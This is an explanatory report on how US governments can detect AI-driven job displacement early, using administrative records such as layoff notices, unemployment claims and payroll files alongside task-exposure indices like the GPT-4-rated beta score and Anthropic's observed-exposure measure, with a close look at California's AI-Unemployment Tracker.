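# Detecting AI Job Displacement Early: Administrative Records and Task-Exposure Indices

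## What job displacement is and where it leaves a record

Job displacement is the loss of an existing job for reasons that lie with the employer, not the worker. In the United States, import competition, factory automation and the internet displaced millions of people over the past fifty years. Beech (2026) judges in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that the country had neither the data nor the policies to respond well. Generative AI, which reached the general public in late 2022, has renewed concern about job losses, and governments want to find out early whether it is displacing workers. They can use task-exposure indices, in which researchers score each occupation by how much of its work AI could do or is already used for. They can also use records that employers, workers and public agencies produce in their ordinary business,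 such as job advertisements, payrolls, layoff notices, benefit claims and tax filings.

### Displacement and the changes that resemble it

The official American definition of job displacement comes from a household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) defines displaced workers as employees aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift. Technology is not among these reasons. A clerk replaced by a language model would probably answer "position abolished", and so would a clerk whose employer had merged two departments. Displacement by AI is the narrower case in which someone loses an existing job because AI does its work.

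Much of what AI might do to employment falls outside that definition. Employers may reduce hiring, and the people this hurts are hard to identify because applicants cannot know which vacancies would otherwise have existed. In attrition, someone quits or retires and the employer does not fill the post. Tasks can also change while the job stays, as when a paralegal stops drafting contracts and starts checking drafts. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) measures how often workers switch activities within a job separately from how often they switch jobs. People also move between occupations. If a bank turns ten tellers into sales advisers, the count of tellers falls by ten but nobody is out of work, so a shrinking occupation is not in itself evidence of displacement.

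A bill before Congress makes some of the same distinctions. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), introduced by Senators Hawley and Warner, would require publicly traded companies, federal agencies and some private companies to report four numbers every quarter: people laid off, people hired, vacated positions that the employer decided not to fill, and workers in retraining, in each case substantially because of AI. Three members of the House introduced a House version in June 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). The count of unfilled positions would capture attrition, but only for posts that had been occupied during the previous quarter, so it would exclude the positions at a growing company that would have added fifty analysts but added none because of AI.

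### How a firm shrinks

The size of any workforce follows from one line of arithmetic:

Employment next month = employment now + hires − separations

Hires are all additions to the payroll during the month, and separations are all departures from it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* divides separations into three categories: quits; layoffs and discharges; and other separations, which are retirements, transfers to other sites, disability and death.

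A firm of 1,000 people that loses 15 a month to quits and retirements stays at 1,000 if it hires 15 replacements each month. If AI then takes over part of the work and management wants a smaller staff, the firm could stop hiring, which would leave it with 985 people after one month and 820 after a year. It could instead keep hiring 15 a month and also lay off 15, as a firm might if it were dismissing clerks while recruiting engineers, and its headcount would fall at the same rate.

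| | Hires per month | Quits and retirements per month | Layoffs per month | Employment after 12 months | Layoffs that could lead to a benefit claim, over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces everyone | 15 | 15 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Stops hiring | 0 | 15 | 0 | 820 | 0 |
| Hires and lays off | 15 | 15 | 15 | 820 | 180 |

The two shrinking firms differ in the last column. In California, workers can draw unemployment benefits if they earned enough beforehand and lost their job through no fault of their own (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*). People who quit or retire do not usually qualify. The 180 applicants whom the second firm never hired do not qualify either, unless they have lost another job. So firms may be cutting staff even when claims do not rise with unemployment, a pattern that Equitable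 Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports for 2026.

A firm cannot shrink by attrition faster than its people leave, so if management wants 180 fewer staff by next month, it has to lay people off. Gradual substitution of AI for labour could therefore go on for a long time with few layoffs, while sudden substitution would be much easier to detect. Attrition may also slow down, since people presumably quit less when other employers have stopped hiring too.

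The same arithmetic holds nationally. American employers made 5.4 million hires in October 2026 and recorded 5.2 million separations, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). The net gain was roughly 200,000 jobs, from more than ten million hires and separations. A fall in hires of under 4% would have erased that gain with no increase in layoffs. Most separations are quits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) put quits at 3.1 million in July 2026, and layoffs and discharges at 1.7 million.

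Even the 1.7 million monthly layoffs and discharges are a poor measure of displacement, because most of them don't involve displaced workers. At that pace, three years would bring about 60 million layoffs and discharges, yet the household survey found 7.4 million displaced people for all of 2023 to 2025. The larger figure includes firings for misconduct, the end of seasonal jobs and suspensions of little more than a week, and it counts a person again at each job loss. Survey respondents may also have forgotten some job losses, which would explain part of the gap.

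### The traces of one lost job

A hypothetical clerk processes claims in an 80-person office of an insurance company with 2,000 employees. In early January, management decides that an AI system will do the office's work and that the office will close on 1 May. The company is also advertising for one more clerk then.

A firm's decision to replace workers with AI leaves no public record. The nearest thing is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Firms answer yes or no, and as Beech points out, the Bureau does not link their answers to what happens to their workers.

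Within days the company withdraws its job advertisement. This is the earliest outward sign, because the National Labor Exchange, a database that draws postings from company websites and state job banks, updates daily. The sign is ambiguous, though, since companies also withdraw advertisements when they have found someone. The official monthly survey of job openings will also reflect the change, but it reports openings by industry, not occupation.

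Suppose an employer decides not to hire an extra clerk who would have started in February. Federal law generally gives employers 20 days to report each new hire to a state directory, according to the Maryland Department of Human Services' *New Hires FAQs*, and the states pass these reports on to a national one. The hire would have entered a government file by March, but because it never happened, there is no record of it. An analyst can detect the missing hire only by comparing the number of actual hires with an estimate of how many would otherwise have occurred. This is the main reason reduced hiring is harder to establish than displacement.

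On 2 March, 60 days before the closure, the company sends out a layoff notice. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires private employers with at least 100 staff to notify the workers, the state and the local government before closing a site where 50 or more people will lose their jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* explains that a mass layoff short of a closure requires notice only if it affects at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the site's staff, or at least 500 people regardless of share. The firm of 1,000 in the earlier example could therefore dismiss all 180 people from a single site on one day without having to give notice under the Act, as long as the cut did not amount to a plant closing. Employers do not send these notices to the federal government, so there is no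 national file.

The clerk leaves on 1 May. The company's payroll records the change at the next pay run, and if an outside firm runs that payroll, the firm's monthly files will include the change soon afterwards. The government's turnover survey includes the departure in its May total, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish in early July if it keeps to its current schedule.

If the clerk applies for unemployment benefits, the application is an initial claim. Hyman and colleagues looked at claims from workers at companies with known layoff dates and found that they begin to arrive in the week of the layoff. In California, applicants pick their occupation from a drop-down menu, so researchers can tell a clerk's claim from a truck driver's. The Department of Labor publishes national totals weekly. Each further week the clerk stays on benefits, up to 26 weeks in California, produces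 a continuing claim. But a clerk who finds another job quickly, or who doesn't know about the benefits, never appears in the claims records.

The wage record comes last. Employers report to the state every quarter what they paid each worker. The report for April to June still includes the clerk, who earned a month's pay in April, so the first quarter without any pay from the insurer is July to September. The Census Bureau combines these reports into a national file through its Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme, with a delay of four to six months. Counting from the end of the quarter, researchers would see the clerk's absence between late January and late March of the following year, more than twelve months after management made its decision. These matched employer-employee data link each worker to each employer over time, so they also contain the clerk's next job and its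 pay.

### Administrative data and surveys

Most of these traces are administrative data: records, such as benefit claims, that were created to run a programme or a business. Statisticians later use them for other purposes, such as measuring the effects of AI. In a survey, by contrast, statisticians first decide what they want to know and then question a sample.

Administrative data cover far more jobs than surveys do. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles largely from state unemployment insurance records, covers about 95% of nonfarm payroll jobs. The monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate reaches about 60,000 households, and the employer survey behind the figures for hires and separations reaches about 21,000 establishments. These samples are large enough for national totals but too small for reliable estimates of narrow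 groups, such as computer programmers in their early twenties. But what administrative files record depends on the programme's rules, so if a state tightens eligibility for unemployment benefits, claims fall even if job losses do not.

Surveys can collect information that no programme needs in order to operate, such as why a job ended or whether a person without work is looking for it, and household surveys also cover the self-employed. But their results can be slow to appear. The displacement survey runs every second January and covers the three preceding calendar years, so a worker who lost a job in January 2024 first entered the published figures in August 2026, two years and seven months later.

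The two kinds of data are not fully independent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics draws its employer sample almost entirely from the quarterly census, and a new establishment takes about a year to appear there. Until then, the Bureau estimates hiring at new firms with a model based on past patterns. If AI were creating jobs mainly at start-ups, the monthly turnover figures would reflect projected rather than observed hiring at those firms.

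Private payroll companies hold administrative data. ADP, the most prominent source in research on AI and employment, runs payroll for one in six American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe its files as administrative payroll data, which is accurate because ADP keeps them to pay people. The files are monthly, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses them to follow more than 730 occupations. But ADP's clients are not representative of the economy in the way that the quarterly census is.

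Job postings are a by-product of recruiting, though people often group them with these sources because they too exist before any researcher asks a question. Unlike a payroll entry, which records that an employer paid someone, a posting records at most that an employer meant to hire, and some employers advertise jobs they do not intend to fill.

### What warning is for, and five tests of a source

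How soon a government needs data on job losses depends on what it would do with them. With a few weeks' notice of a closure, a state can send its Rapid Response unit to the site, as the US Labor Department's *WARN booklet for Employers* (2019) describes, and workers can look for jobs or start training while they are still being paid. Earlier signs of a trend across an occupation or region would allow more. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) mentions job-search help, retraining and health coverage as support the state could direct where it is needed. A government could also repair its benefit system, which may be the best use of an early signal because staff and computer systems take months to put in place. NELP's *AI is New, The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) cites the pandemic as a warning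 against waiting for mass job loss before building the systems to handle it.

Warning alone appears to do little for displaced workers. About 45% of the long-tenured workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 had received written notice, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no statistically significant difference between their re-employment rates and those of workers without it. The comparison is crude, since employers who give notice may differ from those who do not, but it suggests that the help workers get after a notice matters more than the notice itself. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act funds no training.

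Five properties decide how useful a source is for this purpose: reporting lag, coverage, occupational detail, information on cause, and access.

Reporting lag is the time between an event and its appearance in usable data. It ranges from days for job postings to months for wage records, and it is negative for layoff notices because they come before the job loss. Coverage is which workers and events the record includes. Benefit claims and wage records both leave out independent contractors, and layoff notices leave out small employers. Most American wage records also lack occupational detail. They identify the employer's industry but not the worker's job, although a growing number of states now collect job titles. Without job titles, an analyst can see that an insurer lost 80 people but not whether they were clerks or cleaners.

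A record's usefulness depends on who can access it as well as what it contains. The National Directory of New Hires combines new-hire reports, quarterly wages and unemployment insurance data, which would make it close to ideal for monitoring hires and separations. But OCSE, the federal child support office, runs it to locate parents who owe support, and the law restricts its use to child support agencies and a short list of others. Access to private payroll files depends on the company's consent.

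Information on cause is the scarcest of the five. A benefit claim can show that the clerk lost the job through no fault of their own, and a payroll file can show that the pay stopped, but hardly any of the records along the way have a place to enter AI as the reason. Analysts have to get that information from outside the records, usually by looking up the worker's occupation in a task-exposure index, which they can't do if the record doesn't list an occupation.

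## How task-exposure indices are built and how well they predict job loss

The most widely used task-exposure index comes from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, first released in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT. Economists were still using its scores in 2026.

### From a list of tasks to a score

The index starts from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks people perform in each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues used 19,265 tasks from 1,016 occupations. For each one, raters judged whether a large language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half, with no loss of quality, and chose a label:

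- E1: a chatbot such as ChatGPT could halve the time on its own.
- E2: the chatbot alone could not, but it could with additional software, such as a tool that retrieves documents or handles images.
- E0: neither could halve the time at the same quality.

The occupation's score, β, counts E1 tasks in full and E2 tasks at half:

β = share of tasks labelled E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks labelled E2

Suppose an occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks, and raters label six of them E1, eight E2 and six E0. The E1 share is 0.30 and the E2 share is 0.40, so β is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. In practice, the index gives tasks that O*NET lists as core twice the weight of supplemental ones. If only the six E1 tasks were core, β would be 0.62.

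An occupation with ten E1 tasks and ten E0 tasks also scores 0.50, as does one with 20 E2 tasks, even though a chatbot alone would not halve the time needed for any of them. The score therefore does not measure the share of a job that AI can do. The halved-time criterion, which Eloundou and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary, also gives the same label to a task that AI makes twice as fast and a task that it could do entirely. They define exposure as potential economic impact, without distinguishing between helping workers and replacing them.

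Human raters and GPT-4 produced the labels. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, few of whom had worked in the occupations they were judging. Humans and GPT-4 assigned the same label about 66% of the time, and the correlation between their task scores was 0.59. Survey researchers had the highest β in the human ratings, at 84%, while mathematicians scored 100% in GPT-4's ratings.

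The half weight on E2 has a large effect on the results. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) counted 36 million American workers in occupations that score above 0.5 on GPT-4's labels with the usual weight. The count falls to 5.5 million if E2 tasks are given no weight and rises to 74 million if they are given full weight. The choice of weight is a judgement about how much to count software that does not exist yet, and they argue that no data can settle it. Some of that software has since appeared. When they had seven newer models label the tasks with the AI systems of 2026 in mind, six gave the E1 label more often than GPT-4 had.

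### Abilities and observed use

An older method scores human abilities instead of tasks. Edward Felten and colleagues (2018) asked gig workers how applications of AI relate to human abilities, then scored each occupation by the abilities it requires. This method is less precise for language models, since a judge and a proofreader both depend heavily on reading but AI might do very different shares of their work. Eloundou and colleagues found almost no relationship between Felten's scores and their own after accounting for several other indices.

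Usage-based indices rely on what people already do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to O*NET tasks. It sorts the conversations into automating use, where a person hands over the whole task, and augmenting use, where the person and the model work on it together. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) illustrates the difference with the requests "translate this into French" and "let's write this report together".

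The share of conversations on Claude's website that augmented work rather than automating it fell from 57% in January 2025 to about 47% in a later edition, then rose to 52% in November 2025. With the November figure, Anthropic noted that it had changed the product in the meantime. A shift towards automation could therefore come from a new software feature without any change in what employers are doing.

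Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined usage with β into a measure they call observed exposure. A task counts only if GPT-4's label in the 2023 index was E1 or E2 and it appears at least 100 times in a sample of work-related Claude traffic. It then receives a weight between 0.5, for purely augmenting use, and 1, for full automation. The occupation's score is the average of these weights over all its tasks, with each task counted according to the share of working time it takes up:

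observed exposure = sum of (share of working time × weight), where the weight is 0 for tasks that fail either test

Suppose that five of the 14 E1 and E2 tasks in the 20-task occupation have enough traffic to count, and that three of the five are automated and two are augmented. If every task takes equal time, observed exposure is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.20, compared with a β of 0.50.

Massenkoff and McCrory put theoretical exposure at 94% for computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure at 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives and data entry keyers. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have zero observed exposure.

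Observed exposure has the advantage of changing as people's use of AI changes, and since June 2026 Anthropic (2026) has published its usage data in monthly aggregates. But the data cover only one company's products. They omit a lawyer's use of a specialised legal service, for example, and programmers may rank first partly because Claude is popular for coding. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) warns that usage can severely understate what AI can do in sectors that are slow to adopt it.

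### Where the indices disagree

Mouchel and colleagues also built an index of their own. They gave their seven models news articles and research abstracts to consult, and combined the models' labels so that the result followed Claude usage as closely as possible. Some of the largest changes from β are in familiar occupations:

| Occupation | β from GPT-4's 2023 labels | Mouchel and colleagues' index, 2026 |
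|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

If a government offered retraining to occupations scoring above 0.6, court reporters would qualify only under the older index and paralegals only under the newer one. Overall, though, the two indices rank occupations in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The choice of index therefore matters more for a programme aimed at particular occupations than for a study that divides the workforce into broad groups.

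Across 756 occupations, β has a correlation of 0.64 with observed exposure. Part of this correlation is built in, because a task counts towards observed exposure only if it scores at least 0.5 on β. Among tasks that meet this threshold, β barely predicts which ones people use Claude for. When a task with Claude usage is compared with a task without it, the one with usage has the higher β only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Brookings points out that some clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on usage.

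Older indices agree even less. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) compared scores from a decade of studies and found that one score explained 11% of the variation in another on average, a correlation of about 0.33. Some pairs were negatively correlated. The scores measure exposure to different technologies, from industrial robots to language models, so they should not agree closely, but policymakers have sometimes treated them as interchangeable estimates of "automation risk".

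Results also depend on which AI model does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Michelle Yin and colleagues had three newer models apply the 2023 rubric unchanged, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Disagreement was greatest for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* adds that the models' rankings of occupations barely correlate. This weak correlation is hard to reconcile with the close agreement between Mouchel and colleagues' index and β. Mouchel and colleagues averaged seven models, which probably helped, and the material they gave the models to read may have helped too, but it is unclear how much of the difference these choices explain.

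### Tests against unemployment and hiring

Frank and colleagues tested the indices against job loss. They used monthly counts of people receiving unemployment benefits from 2010 to 2020, by state and by the occupation they had last worked in. From these they calculated unemployment risk, the number of recipients from an occupation divided by recipients plus employed workers. An occupation's share of employment was a poor substitute for this measure. In Nebraska's computer and mathematical occupations, for example, employment share and unemployment risk rose together.

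No single index predicted unemployment risk well. The best explained 10.7% of the variation across occupations, states and months, and most explained under 3%. A statistical model combining the indices explained 29.8%. A baseline model using workers' education and skills, the state, the year and the month explained 57.4%. Adding the exposure scores to the baseline raised this to 75.5%, and the researchers interpret the increase as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment.

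The evidence for that interpretation is weaker than it looks. The unemployment data distinguish only about 22 broad occupation groups, and each exposure score is a fixed number for each group. A statistical model with a dozen such scores can nearly reproduce each group's usual level of unemployment, whatever the reason for it. Construction workers, for example, often claim benefits because projects end and winters are cold. The study period also ends before ChatGPT's release. In the combined model, occupations with higher exposure to language models had slightly lower unemployment risk, as one would expect of office jobs in the 2010s. The study shows that relying on a single index is unwise, but it cannot show whether β predicts displacement by language models.

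Massenkoff and McCrory used the monthly household survey to compare unemployment among workers in the top quarter of observed exposure with unemployment among the 30% of workers who had none, before and after ChatGPT's release. The gap between the groups barely changed, and the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their design could have detected a difference of roughly one percentage point. The result held wherever they set the cut-off for high exposure between the median and the 95th percentile. They also found no clear effect in data on unemployment insurance claimants.

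The results for hiring were different. The share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job in an occupation with no exposure held steady at about 2% a month, while the share who started one in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which they found jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. This drop was only just statistically significant, and workers over 25 saw no such decline. Some of these young people may have stayed in their existing jobs or gone back to education. Still, the combination is what one would expect if employers were reducing hiring without displacing anyone, since the survey has no previous occupation to record for a graduate who has never held a job.

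Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found larger effects in the same household survey. They asked language models what percentage of each task AI could perform at five stages of its development, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to autonomous agents. The score for customer service representatives rises from about 50% with early chatbots to over 80% with reasoning models. Comparing the six months from October 2022 with the six months from October 2024, they found that higher exposure was associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours.

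Their estimates are large enough to call for caution. According to Lund and colleagues, a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a decline in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. At that rate, a 30-point rise like the one for customer service would imply the loss of between a sixth and a quarter of the jobs in two years, which seems too much to attribute to AI alone. Dominski and Lee also acknowledge that the household survey was never meant to represent individual occupations. And comparing two periods cannot by itself rule out a pre-trend, a difference between the groups that was already developing before the supposed cause arrived. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports such a pattern.

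### The record of earlier forecasts

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. They had experts label a small set of occupations as automatable or not, and trained a statistical classifier to extend those judgements to the rest. They did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, though many people read the 47% as a forecast. Frank and colleagues found that Frey and Osborne's scores explained 0.1% of the variation in unemployment risk between 2010 and 2020. A revision by Melanie Arntz and colleagues, which accounted for a fuller set of each occupation's skills, explained 10.7% and was the best single predictor in the comparison.

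In a similar exercise for offshoring in 2009, the economist Alan Blinder estimated that people in other countries could do about a quarter of American jobs remotely. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that a decade later most of those jobs had maintained healthy employment growth. Blinder's estimate could have been right about which jobs were technically possible to offshore and still have been a poor guide to employment.

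Official forecasts are not much of a check on the indices either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034 for every 10 additional points of observed exposure, but its projections have no such relationship with β. Massenkoff and McCrory take this as some validation of their measure, though they also note that the Bureau's past projections added little to simply extending existing trends. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that observed exposure will predict job losses.

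### Why exposure need not mean job loss

Demand for the product is one reason. If AI halves the time for the six E1 tasks in the 20-task occupation, and all tasks take equally long, the same output requires 15% fewer hours. An employer whose sales stay flat can cut staff by 15%, but one whose lower prices bring in 18% more business still needs everyone. With the extra software that the E2 tasks require, the saving rises to 35%, and sales would have to grow by 54% to keep all the workers. Exposure scores don't measure how customers respond to lower prices, which differs greatly between products. Companies might commission far more software if it became cheaper, but few would file more tax returns.

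Tasks can also be complementary, meaning that progress on one makes a worker's other tasks more valuable. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2025) analyse jobs as O-ring processes, in which one badly performed task spoils the whole product. When AI takes over some of the tasks, the worker has more time to do the rest well, so employment might not fall until AI has reached every task. Menaka Hampole and colleagues (2025) find that higher average exposure reduces demand for labour, but that concentration of the exposure in a few tasks can offset this. An average such as β does not show how concentrated the exposure is.

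David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) argue that AI's effect on a job also depends on how much expertise the affected tasks demand. If AI takes over a travel agent's itinerary planning and leaves the agent to issue tickets and collect payments, more people can do the job, so pay may fall even if the number of agents does not. If AI handles the ticketing and payments instead, the remaining work is more specialised, and employers might need fewer agents but pay each of them more. β could be the same in both cases, and a government that tracked only unemployment would miss the fall in pay.

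Finally, employers may be slow to adopt AI even where it works. Raters labelled authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of Claude doing it. Law, existing software and the need for a person to check the result can all slow adoption. When firms do adopt AI, they may change working hours and duties before they cut staff, as Dominski and Lee argue happened with earlier technologies. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. It also reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. The companies were customers describing their experience to their supplier, not a random sample, but their accounts are consistent with Massenkoff and McCrory's findings for young workers.

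Unlike the other reasons, slow adoption can end. In an occupation with high exposure and little AI use today, displacement may not have started yet, so a low unemployment rate there is weak evidence about the next few years.

### How indices and outcome data work together

The best argument for exposure indices is that they are available before anyone has lost a job. Researchers had β within months of ChatGPT's release, before claims or payroll records could have contained much evidence either way. A state could use β to decide which occupations to watch, at almost no cost.

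Most studies of outcomes also need an index to sort workers into groups, because payroll files and benefit claims do not record whether AI caused a job loss. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used β to group the occupations in ADP's payroll files, and California's tracker groups unemployment claims by exposure. Governments therefore usually need both exposure indices and administrative data.

Errors in an index carry over into any study that relies on it. Suppose AI has reduced employment by 4% among the workers it affects and has not changed it among others. If 70% of the workers in the high-exposure group are affected, along with 10% of those in the comparison group, the measured difference is 4% × (0.70 − 0.10), or 2.4%. Such misclassification makes displacement look smaller than it is, and a small effect could become too small to distinguish from random variation. A finding of no effect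 may therefore mean that AI has displaced few people, or that the index put the displaced workers in the wrong group.

Researchers can guard against this by repeating an analysis with several indices and cut-offs. The Economic Innovation Group used five measures of exposure and found similar results with all of them (EIG 2025). Such agreement makes it less likely that a result depends on one research team's decision, such as how much an E2 task should count. The indices could still share an error, such as a failure to account for tasks that O*NET doesn't list.

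## What unemployment benefit claims can show

Unemployment claims are the fastest official count of people losing their jobs, and in California researchers can match them to a task-exposure index. At the end of November 2026, national claims were at their lowest since 1969. Yet Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, shows that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Both can be true because initial claims rise when people lose jobs, and Kaymak found that workers in exposed occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, not losing them faster.

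### How a claim arises

Workers who qualify for benefits still have to decide whether to apply. In California the weekly benefit is half of previous earnings, up to $450, so a software developer who earned $2,500 a week gets 18% of previous pay. This cap gives well-paid office workers, many of whom have high exposure scores, less reason to apply than shop assistants have.

California's unemployment benefit applications record each applicant's county of residence, age, gender, race and ethnicity, education, last employer's industry, and occupation, according to *AI and the Labor Market* by EDD, the state agency that runs the programme. Applicants select the occupation themselves, and the agency does not verify it.

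Initial claims measure how many people start on benefits in a given week, while continuing claims measure how many are receiving them. California's count of initial claims includes new claims and what the agency calls additional claims, which people file to reopen an earlier claim in the same benefit year after returning to work and losing that job too. A film editor who claims in March, works through April and May, and claims again in June therefore counts twice.

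### The record lows of late 2026

Americans filed 181,000 initial claims in the week ending 28 November 2026. The four-week average was 194,000, and no week of the year had exceeded 230,000, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). Seasonal adjustment is unreliable around Thanksgiving, so the 181,000 may be too low, but claims had been close to 200,000 since mid-September. But employment was not growing much. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that the country lost 6,000 jobs in November and that unemployment was 4%.

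Claims can be low because employers lay off few people or because few of those laid off file. Several labour economists quoted in Marketplace's *Do low jobless claims tell an accurate story anymore?* (2026) suspect that low filing is part of the reason. Only 24% of unemployed Americans were receiving benefits in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 35% to 40% until the early 2000s. Sixteen states have cut the maximum duration of benefits below the traditional 26 weeks, in some cases to 12. Michele Evermore of the National Employment Law Project, who worked on unemployment insurance at the Labor Department, no longer considers claims a reliable indicator.

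The unemployed include people who quit, people looking for a first job and people whose benefits have run out, so the 24% is not the share of laid-off workers who file. Comparing claims with layoffs is rougher but more relevant. At 230,000 a week, claims would come to about a million a month, while employers laid off or discharged 1.7 million people in July. Some of the 1.7 million were fired for misconduct and could not qualify, but many others evidently did not apply.

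If the share of laid-off workers who file dropped from 60% to 50%, claims would fall by a sixth, for example from 240,000 a week to 200,000, with no change in layoffs. *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026) charts the four-week average, which has mostly stayed between those two numbers since 2022. There is no evidence that filing fell that far in so short a time. But comparisons with 1969 are close to meaningless, and the direction of claims within a single year, when the rules change little, is more informative than their level. Ben Ayers, an economist at the insurer Nationwide, makes this argument to Marketplace. Claims fell during 2026.

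Even a perfect count of layoffs would be little help in detecting AI displacement without information on who lost the jobs, and the weekly national figures include little detail about occupation. If AI displaced 5,000 customer service workers in a week when builders laid off 5,000 fewer people than usual, the total would not change.

### California's tracker, from claim form to monthly count

California began publishing unemployment benefit claims broken down by AI exposure in June 2026. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built the AI-Unemployment Tracker with the state agency. Hyman and colleagues describe it as the first such tool in the country. The foreign evidence they cite is from Denmark and covers employment at firms that adopted AI, not benefit claims.

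The tracker begins with the occupation that the applicant selected. These occupations follow the three-digit level of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an older federal classification. Exposure scores exist for much narrower occupations, so the researchers average the scores of all the narrower occupations under each three-digit heading, weighted by 2021 employment in California.

The heading "Computing and Account-Recording Occupations", for example, covers insurance processing clerks, with a β of 0.83, and bookkeepers, with 0.80. It also covers stock clerks and order fillers, who score 0.18 and make up a fifth of the employment under the heading, and umpires and referees. Hyman and colleagues assign the weighted average, 0.53, to everyone who selects the heading. The clerk from the closed insurance office would therefore get a score that is too low for the job, and a laid-off order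 filler would get one that is much too high.

The researchers then sort claims into three groups. The high-exposure group contains claims with a β of 0.49 or above, the top quarter of scores, so it includes both the insurance clerk and the order filler.

| Exposure group | β | Share of initial claims, 2017–19 | Share of initial claims, 2023–25 | New claimants with at least a bachelor's degree, 2023–25 |
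|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.49 or above | 27.8% | 30.3% | 46% |
| Moderate | 0.12 to 0.48 | 41.0% | 39.6% | 21% |
| Low | below 0.12 | 31.1% | 30.2% | 6% |

The tracker also sorts occupations by the share of Claude traffic in December 2024 and January 2025 that involved their tasks. This share measures relative use and differs from Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure. Computer programmers account for 6.2% of the traffic, while proofreaders, whose β is 0.98, account for 0.04%. By this measure, 38% of claims in 2023–25 were high-exposure.

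Finally, the Lab adds up the claims in each group by month and publishes the result about two weeks after the month ends, which is fast for data this detailed. However, the headline figure is a three-month average, so it is slower to show a sudden change. If high-exposure claims jumped by 9,000 in one month and stayed there, the average would rise by 3,000 in the first month and reflect the full increase only in the third.

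### What the tracker has found

Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims. Apart from the pandemic, claims from the three groups moved roughly in parallel from 2019 to May 2026. The researchers got the same result using Massenkoff and McCrory's newer exposure measure. When they defined high exposure more narrowly, down to the top 1%, claims showed sharper spikes but the same overall trend.

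The high-exposure share rose by 2.5 percentage points between the two periods in the table, but Hyman and colleagues report no statistically significant increase. I would not read much into a significant increase either, because the tracker does not divide claims by the number of people employed.

 If exposed occupations grew faster than others over those years, their share of claims would have grown even with an unchanged risk of layoff.

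Claims from bachelor's degree holders in high-exposure occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They were still about 16,000 a month in May 2026. Claims from graduates in low-exposure occupations rose less.

AI is an unlikely explanation for the 2023 peak, which came only eight months after ChatGPT's release. Technology companies were then cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic, and interest rates were high. Claims also tend to peak in summer, so comparing November with July exaggerates the rise. The later numbers are stronger evidence of an AI effect, since the post-pandemic correction should have faded by 2026. But Hyman and colleagues also found that, among graduates, claims from high- and low-exposure occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT. The comparison group is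 also small, because few people in low-exposure occupations have degrees.

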